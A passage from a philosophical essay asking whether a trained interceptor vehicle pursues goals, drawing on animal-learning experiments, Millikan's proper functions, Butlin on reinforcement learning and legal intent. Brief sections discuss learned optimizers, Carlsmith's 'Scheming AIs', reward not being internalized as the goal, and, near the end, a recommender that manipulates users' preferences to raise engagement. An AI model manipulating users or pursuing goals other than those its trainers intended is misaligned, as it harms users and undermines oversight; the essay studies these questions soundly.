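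List uses a more exact condition, under which a mental state is the "difference-making" cause of an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would also have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. The jammed rudder fails the second half, since the same coordinates would not have jammed it on a cooler day. The condition doesn't fully solve Davidson's problem, because a climber who was always unnerved by such thoughts would satisfy both halves. But an engineer can use it to check whether changing the state that supposedly represents the goal changes the action, and whether it does so across a range of circumstances.

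### The blue-minimizing robot

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander uses an imaginary robot to illustrate a system without a goal. The robot moves forward, scans the scene with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone who watches it for a while will say that it is ridding the world of blue objects.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that produces a hologram of something blue. The robot fires at the hologram, and the beam passes through it. The robot never fires at the projector, although destroying it would reduce the amount of blue. Adding intelligence would not necessarily help, because if the robot had a module that understood projectors perfectly but had no connection to the laser, it would still fire at the hologram. Nothing in its program would lead it to stop someone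 from opening a tin of blue paint, or to protect its laser from damage. The robot carries out a behavior, and the amount of blue in the world does not affect what it does next.

A supporter of the behavioral view can accept all this and say that the robot persists only within a narrow range of disturbances. The two views disagree about what happens if an engineer widens that range by adding a rule for shooting projectors, then one for confiscating paint, then several hundred more. On the behavioral view, the robot gradually acquires the goal of reducing blue, while on the representational view it has more rules but still no goal. The difference would show only in a situation that none of the rules covered, where a robot that represented "less blue" and could work out how to bring it about might still find something useful to do.

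### Making the food unpleasant

Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, so he would not have applied his account to a rat. Psychologists nevertheless found a way to test whether a rat's behavior depends on a representation of what it will get.

When pressing a lever has produced food, a rat may keep pressing because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever now simply triggers pressing. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) recounts that many theorists preferred the second explanation for most of the twentieth century. They held that reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response without becoming part of what the animal has learned. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations with a procedure called outcome devaluation, but not by watching the rat press.

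1. The experimenter trains the animal to press the lever for a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unpleasant, usually by letting the animal eat it and then injecting lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
3. The animal returns to the lever, and the experimenter counts its presses without delivering any food.

The lever never led to illness, so the second step gives the animal no reason to avoid it and does not weaken a direct link between lever and pressing. If the animal now presses less, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad. The food has to be withheld in the last step because nauseating pellets after each press would punish pressing, and even a pure habit would fade. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* therefore treats a change on the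 first occasion after devaluation as the hallmark of behavior controlled by a goal.

The classic demonstration is by Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. According to Nelson, the rats earned 50 rewards when every press earned a reward, and then 50 more at an average of one for every nine presses. Adams and Dickinson then gave half the rats an aversion to the earned food and the other half an aversion to the free food, so both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for something they used to eat in the test chamber. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less when no food came, which showed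 that their pressing depended on which food it had produced. A further test, with food restored, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Later work made such a drop harder to interpret. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse for half the rats, to get sugar solution. Some rats were injected with lithium chloride right after drinking the sugar, and the others six hours later, too late to connect the two. The next day, without any sugar, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it again reduced the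 first action but did not affect the second.

Balleine and colleagues infer that two processes are involved. After devaluation, an action right next to the reward declines because of a learned association between cues and reward, like the one that makes a dog salivate at a bell. An action further from the reward depends on how the animal experienced the outcome when consuming it. A drop after devaluation therefore doesn't always show that an animal is acting on a desire, and an action some distance from the food is a better test.

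### What long training does to the lever press

In 1982 Adams repeated the test with different amounts of training. Every press was rewarded, and some rats earned 100 rewards while others earned 500. After devaluation, the rats with 100 rewards pressed less, but the rats with 500 pressed as much as rats that still liked the food. The rats with 500 had also acquired the aversion, because they pressed less when pellets came again. *Stimulus control of habits* reports the same pattern in a later experiment, in which rats with an aversion pressed as often as the control group while no pellets came, and less often once pellets returned.

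A rat's sensitivity to devaluation of the reward evidently depends on how long it has been exposed to the reward as well as how often it has pressed the lever. Nelson describes experiments by Adams in which some rats made about 500 presses for only 100 rewards. Those that did so within two days remained sensitive, but those whose training was spread over ten days did not. In another comparison, rats that received most of their pellets free, with the levers out of reach, and earned only 100 were also insensitive.

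The reward schedule also affects whether rats respond to devaluation. In a 1983 experiment, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams rewarded some rats according to the number of presses and others for the first press after a certain time had passed, so rats on the timed schedule gained little by pressing faster. After only two sessions, the rats on the timed schedule no longer responded to devaluation, but the others did.

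Long training doesn't always have this result. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats on several actions and rewards at once and found that a heavily practiced action was as sensitive to devaluation as a moderately practiced one. Dickinson and colleagues suggested that rats trained this way keep noticing the connection between their actions and the rewards because they spend part of their time doing something else. A rat that presses one lever at a steady rate rarely finds out what happens when it stops.

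The most important finding for the representational view, reported by Nelson, is that overtrained rats became sensitive to devaluation again when experimenters inactivated the infralimbic cortex, an area at the front of the brain. The rats had apparently known all along that pressing produced a certain food, but something had kept that knowledge from affecting their pressing. If so, finding a representation of food in an overtrained rat's brain is not enough to conclude that the rat was pressing to get food. An investigator would also have to show that the representation was driving the lever press.

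### A belief about the result and a desire for it

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned these methods into a general standard in 1990. Under their standard, an animal's action should be explained by intention only if it results from a belief that the action causes the outcome and a desire for the outcome, working together rationally. Experimenters test for the desire by devaluing the outcome, and for the belief by changing the relation between action and outcome, for example by delivering the food regardless of what the animal does. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that researchers define goal-directed behavior by the effects of these two manipulations.

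A harsher test of the belief is the omission schedule, on which food comes only if the animal refrains from acting. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and pecked at it whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked. The signal stopped predicting food, and the pecking died away. Once the bird had stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials.

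Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff argued that an animal might reasonably go on believing that an action works if it still got food fairly often. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't fit the cycle, because the food that the pigeon gets by not pecking makes it start pecking again. A bird that acted on a belief about the effects of pecking would have learned from that food not to peck. Lever pressing, unlike the pigeon's pecking, can show such a belief. In a 1998 experiment, rats that had earned 120 rewards on each of two levers learned to leave alone the lever that delayed a sugar reward, but rats that had earned 360 on each did not.

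Failing one of these tests doesn't prove that an animal has no desire. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that press for sugar solution when hungry and then become thirsty instead. The change affects their pressing only if they have already drunk the solution while thirsty and so learned that it relieves thirst. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the pressing was automatic. But Heyes and Dickinson also think researchers can be too cautious about ruling desire out. People readily explain even sunflowers by what they want, and a claim that such states are real is credible only if someone can say what would count against it.

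Their explanation of why the tests have to be so contrived also applies to trained controllers. An animal's reflexes will look sensible in the surroundings evolution has fitted it to, so only unusual surroundings can distinguish a reflex from a choice. Reward training fits a controller to its training conditions in much the same way, so a smooth interception under those conditions is weak evidence about what produced it.

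### Devaluing the interceptor's target

For the interceptor, contact with the target is the equivalent of food. The matching test would be to make contact bad in a setting away from the chase, then release the vehicle at a distance and see whether it still approaches the target.

The interceptor fails this test because its policy is fixed and no input can indicate that contact is now bad. It would also fail the test of belief. If a technician crossed two wires so that a command to bank left rolled the vehicle right, the network would keep commanding left as the target moved further away.

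This result is somewhat unfair, because the rat can learn between training and test and the interceptor can't. A desire would also fail the test if nothing could change it. A better experiment would let the network learn in between. Engineers could train it to hit two kinds of vehicle, A and B, with an extra input that indicates which kind is ahead. They would then make two copies and train each further in episodes that start with the vehicles already touching, penalizing one copy for staying in contact with A and the other for staying in contact with B. After that, they would freeze the weights and release both copies at long range. If the first copy avoided chasing A but still chased B, and the second did the reverse, that would be some evidence that the chase depended on a representation of the outcome. The second copy corresponds to the rats that lost their taste for the free food.

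Even so, a copy might turn away from A without representing contact at all. A network tends to respond alike to similar inputs, so a copy that had learned to back away from A at close range might turn away from it at any range. The engineers would therefore need to make the penalty episodes as different from the chase as possible. The rat experiments have an advantage here because eating a pellet has little in common with pressing a lever.

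A controller with the right parts would pass this test too, so the test does not favor living things as such. If the controller predicted where each course led and kept a separate score for contact, changing the score would change its next command. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a computer model of the relevant brain systems that works in a related way. In the model, the sight of a lever activates a representation of the outcome, hunger or satiety sets the strength of that activation, and the strength biases the choice of action.

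The dial setting on an ordinary thermostat stands for a temperature, and turning the dial immediately changes what the heater does in the right direction, so the setting resembles a desire. But if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will run the cooler whenever the room is cold, so it has nothing resembling a belief about the effects of its actions. Anyone who thinks a represented goal that guides action is enough for pursuit has to accept that thermostats pursue temperatures. Anyone who follows Heyes and Dickinson can reject that conclusion, because they also require such a belief.

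### Search by an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* requires an optimiser to run an internal search as well as represent a goal. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors state that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its inputs and outputs, and they equate optimising for something with pursuing a goal. On their account, most organisms, such as plants, are not "trying" to achieve anything and merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected. The interceptor would not be trying either, because it runs no search.

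Hubinger and his co-authors have a good reason to look inside the system. As with MEG, an analyst can always find some objective that a system's behavior maximizes, even if it is only to behave as it does, so finding one is uninformative. But the system computes its actions from the objective its search uses, so they expect that objective to keep shaping its behavior when conditions change. If an agent learned to find doors in mazes where every door was red, and it searches for routes to red things, it should go to red objects even when the doors are blue.

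They admit in a footnote that this rests on an assumption, and that it is unclear both whether a system needs search to have a coherent objective and whether search is enough to give it one.

A more damaging objection is that people may not meet the definition. Nobody has found a part of the brain that stores an objective and another part that scores options against it. Someone choosing a restaurant may think of two, dismiss one because of a vague memory of a bad meal, and go to the other. *Risks from Learned Optimization* treats humans as optimizers and refers to an objective function stored in the human brain, but it does so in a comparison with evolution that it offers only as an analogy. People are the clearest example of goal pursuit we have, so if they don't meet the definition, the more reasonable conclusion is that internal search using an explicit objective is one way to pursue a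 goal, not a requirement for it. The definition may still identify a class of systems that deserves special attention from safety researchers, which was its original purpose.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

A looser version of the view does not require the goal to have its own place in the system. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) contrasts two ways a system might be directed at a goal. In the clean case, the system has a slot that holds the goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, using a model of the world and means-end reasoning. Changing what is in the slot redirects the same engine. In the messy case, the system's direction emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, and its goals are hard to separate from its beliefs and skills.

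Carlsmith links this to a second contrast, between brittle and flexible behavior. Brittle behavior is called "sphex-ish", after the Sphex wasp, which supposedly drags its prey to its burrow, goes in to inspect, and repeats the inspection every time an experimenter moves the prey a little. A sphex-ish system stops promoting its apparent goal after a small change in its inputs. Carlsmith regards this as a matter of degree and puts humans somewhere in the middle, because they can reason out how to do an unfamiliar task but also sometimes reach into the cookie jar without having decided to.

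Whether a system relies more on explicit reasoning or on rules of thumb depends partly on what its training rewards. Varied environments favor explicit reasoning, while a need for speed in a narrow range of environments favors rules of thumb. In Carlsmith's example, a bond trader with well-trained instincts may outperform a colleague who reasons about every trade, but the same instincts would misfire in another market. The interceptor was trained on a single short task that required quick decisions, which favors rules of thumb.

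In a messy system, a goal and a skill can be the same thing. Carlsmith imagines two people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, while Fred enjoys doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, however hard Bob tries, because Bob's compassion affects how he handles the animals, so changing one entry in a list of aims would not turn Bob into Fred.

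This describes people more believably than the 2019 definition does, but it makes the representational view harder to apply. If no separable state represents the goal, an investigator can't change that state and see whether the behavior follows. For the messiest systems, the view risks becoming the behavioral view, since the remaining evidence that the system is directed at anything is how well it adapts. Carlsmith acknowledges that the distinction isn't fully clear to him. He also warns that it may be a mistake to assume that an opaque network's behavior in new conditions will be coherently directed.

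### Goals as models of how things should be

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that a goal is the same type of representation as a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. The usual alternative, a utility function, has to score every possible state of the world. Ngo describes goal-models as local but deep, and utility functions as global but shallow. For example, an architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but she may be unable to score every cathedral that falls short, or say which gamble between two of them she would take.

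If a goal and a picture of the present are the same type of thing, one can speak of the distance between them and of moving from one towards the other. This suits controllers well. A rocket fixed on a target, in Ngo's example, does not calculate how bad it would be to miss in each direction. It keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects when it isn't. He thinks that this works best close to the goal. A high-school student who hopes to run a large company can't steer there by small corrections and first has to choose between plans. (This is his use of the distinction between selection and control.)

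Ngo calls the idea inchoate, partly because he doesn't know what a model of the world is either. The idea would remove the objection that people have no scoring function in their heads, but it isn't clear that representing how things should be is sufficient for pursuit. One reader of the essay brought up the decision transformer, a network that predicts what happens next in records of, for instance, video games. To make it play, a user specifies that the player eventually wins and has the network predict the moves that go with that ending. It plays decently, so a description of the desired result is driving the moves. Yet the network has no notion of what causes what, and it doesn't reliably pick the move most likely to lead to a win. Of the two parts Heyes and Dickinson describe, desire and belief, it has only the desire.

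It is harder to say whether the interceptor has a goal-model than whether it runs a search. It receives the target's relative position, which describes how things are, but it may have no representation of how things should be, with the distance to the target at zero. A simple steering rule can multiply the angle to the target by a constant and turn by that amount. This brings the angle to zero, even though the rule doesn't specify zero as the aim.

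### Whether a trained network only fits outputs to inputs

Some critics would say there is no point in looking for goals inside a trained network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the outputs fall short of what the trainers wanted. In the interceptor's case, it adjusts them to increase reward. The result, they would say, is a device that matches outputs to inputs, and talk of beliefs and goals adds nothing. People usually direct this objection at large language models, whose answers can change with the wording of a question.

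Drawing on the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, List replies that even if training only reduces a loss, it can produce states that represent the world, because representing the world accurately is often the best way to get the outputs right. Similarly, a person who only wants to get from Prague to Toronto will end up with accurate beliefs about flights. We can't infer how a trained system works from what training selects for, so whether a network has such states is largely an empirical question. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found individual units in language models that reliably encode coordinates in space and time. The Sokoban agent's representations of its own future moves are another example.

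Describing a network in terms of weights and sums also doesn't rule out describing it in terms of goals. As List notes, a neuroscientist can describe a voter's brain without mentioning elections, but the voter still raised her arm because she intended to vote yes. Similarly, if a network's actions vary systematically with a state that represents the goal, and no lower-level description explains those actions better, then the state helps cause them.

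The reply refutes the claim that a trained network *cannot* represent a goal, but it gives much less reason to expect that a particular network does. Most of the argument concerns maps of how things are, which training strongly favors when the network has to work out something that its inputs don't directly provide. The interceptor's sensors give it the target's position directly, so it has little left to work out. Training gives it even less reason to represent the goal, because contact was always good and a network can build an unvarying preference into its weights without a separate state to represent it. A controller that had to intercept a vehicle on some flights and escort it on others would need an internal state that registered its current task. Engineers could look for that state, switch it in mid-flight, and see whether the controller changed course.

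## The view that habit and training can supply the goal

If training builds the interceptor's preference for contact into its weights, with no separate state that represents contact, an investigator who looks for a goal inside the network may find nothing. On the third view, the investigator should look at how the interceptor was trained. A woman who locks her front door every morning without thinking still locks it to keep burglars out, and how she acquired the habit may be what makes this true. Similarly, the interceptor banks left when the target is on its left because, during training, banking left in such situations led to contact, and contact earned reward. On this view, that history is enough to make contact the goal of the banking.

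The difficulty is explaining how past effects can give a present action a purpose. Philosophers of biology have worked on the same problem, because hearts and kidneys seem to have a purpose even though nobody designed them.

### Functions that depend on history

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it explains why animals have hearts. Wright's parallel formula for behavior is that a system does B for the sake of G if and only if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs because it tends to bring about G. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) quotes and criticizes this formula. The interceptor seems to meet both of Wright's conditions, since steering at the target tends to bring about contact, and the interceptor steers that way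 because of that tendency.

The formula is too broad, however. Christopher Boorse pointed out that a leak in a gas hose may persist because the escaping gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it. The leak is there because of what it does, but poisoning people isn't its purpose.

Ruth Millikan has a different complaint. Wright's "because" does not refer to history, and she can't see how a present tendency could cause something to exist at present. Her own definition makes the history explicit. Roughly, a thing has F as its "proper function" if it meets either of two conditions:

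- **Direct.** It is a copy of earlier things that did F, thanks partly to the features that the copying preserved, and it exists because they did F.
- **Derived.** It is the product of a device whose own function is to do F, and which normally gets F done by making things like this one.

A heart has a direct function. A chameleon's skin pattern has the derived function of hiding the animal, even if no chameleon has had that pattern before, because the color-changing mechanism exists to hide it.

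Millikan's main argument for this definition is that it accounts for failure. A broken can opener is for opening cans even if it can't open any, and mating displays are for attracting mates even if most of them fail. Theories that start from successful behavior have to treat an unsuccessful attempt as a borderline case of purpose, which seems wrong. "Hunting" and "fleeing" describe what behavior is for, so an animal that catches nothing all day has still been hunting. Similarly, the interceptor's steering is for contact even when it chases a false echo and there is nothing to hit, because earlier steering of that kind produced contact.

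Millikan's definition also helps with the phrase "provided that nothing interferes", which caused trouble for the behavioral view. A mouse is disposed to run from cats, but not under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Defining normal conditions as those in which the mouse works properly would be circular. Average conditions won't do either, because the average place in the universe is nearly empty and close to absolute zero. Millikan argues that we need history to pick out the right conditions, such as those in which the dispositions of earlier mice helped them survive. This test is unusually easy to apply to a trained policy, because the training program specifies the conditions. If no training episode contained a jammer, a jammer that blinds the interceptor is interference. By the same standard, the hovering target that defeated the drone of Gavin and colleagues was probably an abnormal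 condition. The drone failed to catch the target but was still trying to, in Millikan's sense of a behavior's purpose.

It is less clear that a policy meets the definition. Training usually adjusts one set of weights rather than breeding a population of policies and copying the best ones, so nothing obviously reproduces. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses whether new functions require reproduction, in connection with traits that an organism acquires during its life. Justin Garson and David Papineau hold that selection can give a trait a new direct function without reproduction, as long as the trait persists because of its effects. Garson concedes that Millikan's derived functions might account for these traits too. On the derived account, the interceptor's function would come from that of the training program, which is to produce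 vehicles that hit things. The choice between these accounts affects whose goal the vehicle ends up with.

### Why learning and not design

Even if steering has a function, the vehicle may not have a goal, since a heart has a function but pursues nothing. One proposal is that having a goal also requires control. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that an agent must own the mechanism that produces its actions, and that it can come to own it only by learning. On this account, newborn babies are not yet agents, but become agents by acting on the world and noticing what happens.

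Räz's test case resembles an interceptor. An attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves one place along a line. A defender blocks the attack if it moves the same way. At first the defender moves left or right with equal probability, whichever arrow it sees. Each successful block strengthens the link between the arrow shown and the move made, and after enough rounds the defender blocks nearly every attack. Räz compares this trained defender with one wired to make the correct move from the start and one that always moves at random. The designers determine everything the wired defender does, and chance determines what the random one does. The trained defender's links come from neither source, so Räz concludes that they are "up to the model" and that its later moves are rudimentary actions.

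This conclusion doesn't follow. People who cut across a lawn wear a path that nobody planned and that is far from random, but the lawn doesn't control the route. Räz acknowledges that the designers chose both the defender's structure and its learning rule, and treats this as a reason to study models with more freedom.

In one of his variations, the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. Defenders that keep learning recover, and those whose old links fade recover faster but never block quite as reliably. The wired defender would go the wrong way every time, and so would a trained defender whose weights were frozen before the reversal. This is a problem for the interceptor, because its weights are frozen. It still has control if that means having acquired its dispositions by learning, but not if it means being able to learn from mistakes, which it lost when training ended.

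### Butlin on reinforcement learning

Patrick Butlin takes the second option in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) and specifies more exactly which kind of learning matters. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that behavior counts as action when a system learns to produce it in response to an internal state, partly because that state correlates with some feature of the world. For example, a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them good to eat, and comes to peck whenever its visual system enters the state that red pellets cause.

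Butlin objects that an image classifier would meet this condition. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to assign photographs to 1,000 categories. Training gave it an internal pattern that correlates with pandas, and linked that pattern to the answer "panda" because of the correlation. But AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue a goal. Butlin attributes this to its training, in which the program supplied the correct answer for each picture and no answer affected which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, which produced the interceptor, nobody supplies the correct action, and each action affects the situation the system faces next. To do well, the system has to learn actions that help only because of what they lead to.

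He illustrates this with Q-learning, a method behind a network that learned to play Atari games. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that discounts later rewards.

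Suppose contact earns 10 points, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and each update removes the whole error. A wide turn earns nothing, but it puts a vehicle in a position where closing in produces contact. On the first success, the estimate for closing in rises to 10. The next time the vehicle makes the wide turn, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so the estimate for the turn rises to 9. The vehicle will now tend to make the turn because the turn leads to contact, although the vehicle never predicts where the turn leads.

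Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and makes it his criterion for agency. An agent's outputs must result from learning that responds to how outputs affect later inputs and that works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. The interceptor's training used totals for whole episodes, without such estimates for each step. This probably doesn't matter, because Butlin also accepts a method that averages the total reward that followed each action. He excludes a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next.

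A policy that no longer learns is still an agent on this account. Butlin sees some appeal in the view that only systems still able to learn are agents, but he rejects it because he defines agents as things that perform actions, and actions as outputs with the right kind of cause. The interceptor's commands still have that cause after training stops.

Once engineers know how a reinforcement learner behaves, they can train a second network by supervised learning, as they would an image classifier, to give the same output for every input. Butlin says this mimic is not an agent, because its training did not depend on the effects of its outputs. The awkward consequence is that if engineers compressed the interceptor's policy into a smaller network this way, a vehicle running that network would fly exactly the same course but pursue nothing. On Millikan's definition, though, the mimic's steering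 seems to keep its function. The mimic is a kind of copy that exists because the original's steering worked, so its steering would still be for contact.

Some recent accounts of agency would exclude the original too. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the ability to model the results of different possible actions as the essential property of an agent. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require an agent's actions to be grounded in beliefs and desires and to follow coherently from a world model. The interceptor has no such model. Butlin objects that accounts based on reasoning at the moment of action can't easily distinguish AlexNet from the Atari player, since neither does much reasoning. But a supporter of these accounts could accept that neither is an agent.

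Much of this disagreement is about which grade of agency counts as agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) attributes only minimal agency to reinforcement learners in general, and something like acting for reasons only to those that search ahead with a model. In the 2022 paper, he adds that his account of goals is not meant to distinguish goal-directed from habitual behavior in animals. A rat that keeps pressing a lever after its food has become nauseating fails the devaluation test, but it could still have a goal in Butlin's sense.

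### Fast, habitual action

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2022), Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin make the bolder claim that a controller without a model can have something like intentions. They compare a model-free policy to what Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, which is fast and intuitive, rather than System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Herbert Simon described intuition as recognition, in which a familiar situation brings back the response that went with it, and a trained policy works in much the same way. People do most things this way, and we don't conclude that most of what they do is unintentional.

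Psychologists dispute whether there are two such systems, as Ashton and Franklin explain at length. They warn that the comparison does not give claims about machines scientific support from psychology. Their argument depends more on a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. A person does something with the intention of bringing about X if she wants X, believes that what she does might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Planning is not part of this definition. Ashton and Franklin suggest that an agent which gets more reward for X than for other outcomes could be said to want X. If training made an action more likely because it led to X, the resulting policy could be said to embody the belief and act on it.

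Both halves of this are doubtful for the interceptor. Ashton and Franklin say that reinforcement learners necessarily have a reward function, but the reward function is part of the training program, and the vehicle flies without it. Belief is doubtful because crossing the steering wires would not change the network's commands. Ashton and Franklin themselves wonder whether they are "stretching belief too far".

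Ashton and Franklin therefore consider another of Duff's tests, on which an agent intends those effects whose absence would make the action a failure in her own eyes. Some controllers have a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. If the estimate fell sharply when the target escaped, that would be a crude form of disappointment, and an engineer could use it to identify which outcomes the controller was aiming at. The test is promising, but it can't be applied to the interceptor, which carries only its policy and has nothing on board that registers a miss as worse than a hit. Ashton and Franklin conclude more cautiously that we may be able to call model-free agents intentional only when we consider them together with the environment that trained them.

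### Schlosser's condition

Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser to support the claim that habits can be intentional. Schlosser argued in 2019 that an action can be intentional without deliberation, provided that an intention the agent could bring to consciousness starts and guides it. According to Ashton and Franklin, he also requires the agent to have had a conscious intention, either when starting the action or earlier. The woman at her front door meets these conditions because she decided years ago to keep the house locked and could say what she was doing if someone stopped her.

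A habit can supply a goal only if it traces back to an intention of the agent's own. The interceptor doesn't meet this condition, because it never consciously formed an intention and has none that it could bring to mind. Its engineers did form one, but their intention doesn't become the interceptor's, just as a parent who drills a toddler to say "thank you" doesn't give the toddler the intention of being polite.

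A weaker test would drop the demand for consciousness and require only that the habit grew out of behavior that a goal once guided. An overtrained rat could pass, because its pressing once depended on wanting the food. The interceptor still fails, because its commands began as noise and became habits directly. Patsantzis's model-free controller comes closer, because it learned from a solver that planned, but the planning took place in a separate program.

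So Schlosser's argument gives Ashton and Franklin less support than they need. It shows that we can't deny that the interceptor acts intentionally just because it doesn't deliberate in flight. But the argument relies on a past that people have and the interceptor lacks. Anyone who says that the interceptor acts for a goal has to appeal to the history of reward itself, as Millikan and Butlin do.

### Whose goal is it?

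Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularized the slogan that organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers", an idea he took from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. People like sugar because a taste for it helped their ancestors survive and have children. But people don't eat doughnuts in order to have more descendants, and they go on liking them when the sugar is bad for them. A disposition can spread because of some effect without that effect being the organism's goal. In the same way, one could say that contact explains why the interceptor has its heuristics, but that the vehicle merely executes them and any goal of contact belongs to the engineers.

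Butlin's comparison of evolution with learning suggests a reply. Natural selection changes how common a trait is in a population, but no single animal gets feedback about its fitness and adjusts. Learning changes the acting system itself, in response to the effects of its own actions. The interceptor's relation to contact is therefore more like the bird's to red pellets than a person's to fitness, and it seems natural to say that the bird pecks to get food.

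The goal that training supplies can also differ from the engineers' goal. Suppose the engineers want an interceptor but get a sign wrong in the code, so the program rewards escaping and the vehicle becomes excellent at dodging. Its maneuvers persisted through training because they avoided contact, so if what feedback preserved determines the goal, the vehicle's goal is to dodge. On the derived route, however, the training program's function was to produce vehicles that hit things, so this vehicle is a defective product that is still supposed to hit them. Anyone who wants the goal to belong to the vehicle should therefore avoid the derived route.

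It is still unclear which outcome feedback preserved the steering for, since contact led to reward and reward led to the change in the weights. Butlin describes the goal as greater reward, which would mean that the interceptor keeps seeking reward after training, when there is none to get. Contact seems a better candidate, but the history alone doesn't establish that it is the goal. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that a trained agent may not internalize its reward function as its goal, and training can leave a system skilfully directed at something else. On the historical view, such a system still has the goal that earned the reward and keeps failing to reach it, so knowing that goal does little to help predict where the system will go.

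So Yudkowsky's slogan is right about prediction, even if the interceptor does pursue contact. A history of reward explains why the interceptor has its habits, but it gives no reason to expect new behavior if those habits stop working.

### A duplicate without a history

Suppose a fault in a memory chip fills a second vehicle's blank network with random numbers that happen to match the interceptor's weights exactly. The second vehicle will fly just as the interceptor does in every condition. On the historical view, however, only the interceptor pursues its target. Many people will take this as a refutation of that view.

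Millikan discusses the same problem with a molecule-for-molecule double of a person that forms by cosmic accident. She accepts that the double's heart isn't for pumping blood and that its scratching isn't for relieving an itch. She defends this by saying that she is offering a theoretical definition of "purpose", like the statement that water is H₂O, and not describing how people use the word. Competent English speakers can mistake fool's gold for gold, but it still isn't gold. In the actual world, nothing nearly as complicated as a person has ever come together by chance, so goal-directed behavior is a completely reliable sign of the history that a purpose requires. It is a sign in the way that red litmus paper is a sign of acid, and does not itself give the behavior a purpose.

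Butlin, too, thinks that such a replica would not immediately be an agent. Millikan adds that nothing about the replica could be defective, because it is not supposed to do anything. This is hard to accept for the accidental interceptor. If it chased a vehicle across the sky, corrected for every turn and missed by a metre, most people would say that it had failed.

The comparison with gold is also weak because gold and fool's gold behave differently in acid or on a scale, which is part of why chemists care about the distinction, whereas the two interceptors behave alike in every test. The history of the weights is useful to someone who doesn't have them, as evidence of what they are likely to do, but someone who already has them would learn nothing more from it about the vehicle's future flights.

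Engineers commonly train a policy in a simulator and then load it onto a vehicle, so the vehicle that flies has not learned anything. This fits Millikan's definition, which covers copies of copies. Butlin has more difficulty with it, because he says that his claims concern particular implementations and not algorithms. He would need to say that the policy in the simulator and the one on the vehicle are stages of a single system.

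### Legal intent and personhood

Ashton and Franklin want a verdict on intention mainly because the law requires one. Criminal law treats intentional harm as worse than harm done knowingly, recklessly or negligently, and for some offences intent is part of what makes the act wrong. Competition law often prohibits conduct that aims to drive rivals out of business, and fraud involves an intention to deceive. If no algorithm can intend anything, these rules don't apply to what algorithms do.

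The legal defence of automatism can excuse a person who did something in their sleep, and a lawyer might argue that a model-free controller is always in that condition. Provocation covers a momentary loss of control, which looks more like System 1, but it only reduces the blame.

Since the controller can't explain itself, Ashton and Franklin propose judging its intent by the data or simulator that produced its policy. If an interceptor struck a passenger aircraft, investigators would ask what behavior was rewarded in training and whether the training included anything like a passenger aircraft. They would also need to distinguish means from side effects. In Ashton and Franklin's example, a recommender system that maximizes engagement might intend to change its users' preferences if it can't get the engagement otherwise. Their proposal goes beyond the intention quotient, which ignores training.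 But people wrote the reward function and chose the training scenarios, so investigators will often learn more from this evidence about the developers' intentions than about the machine's.

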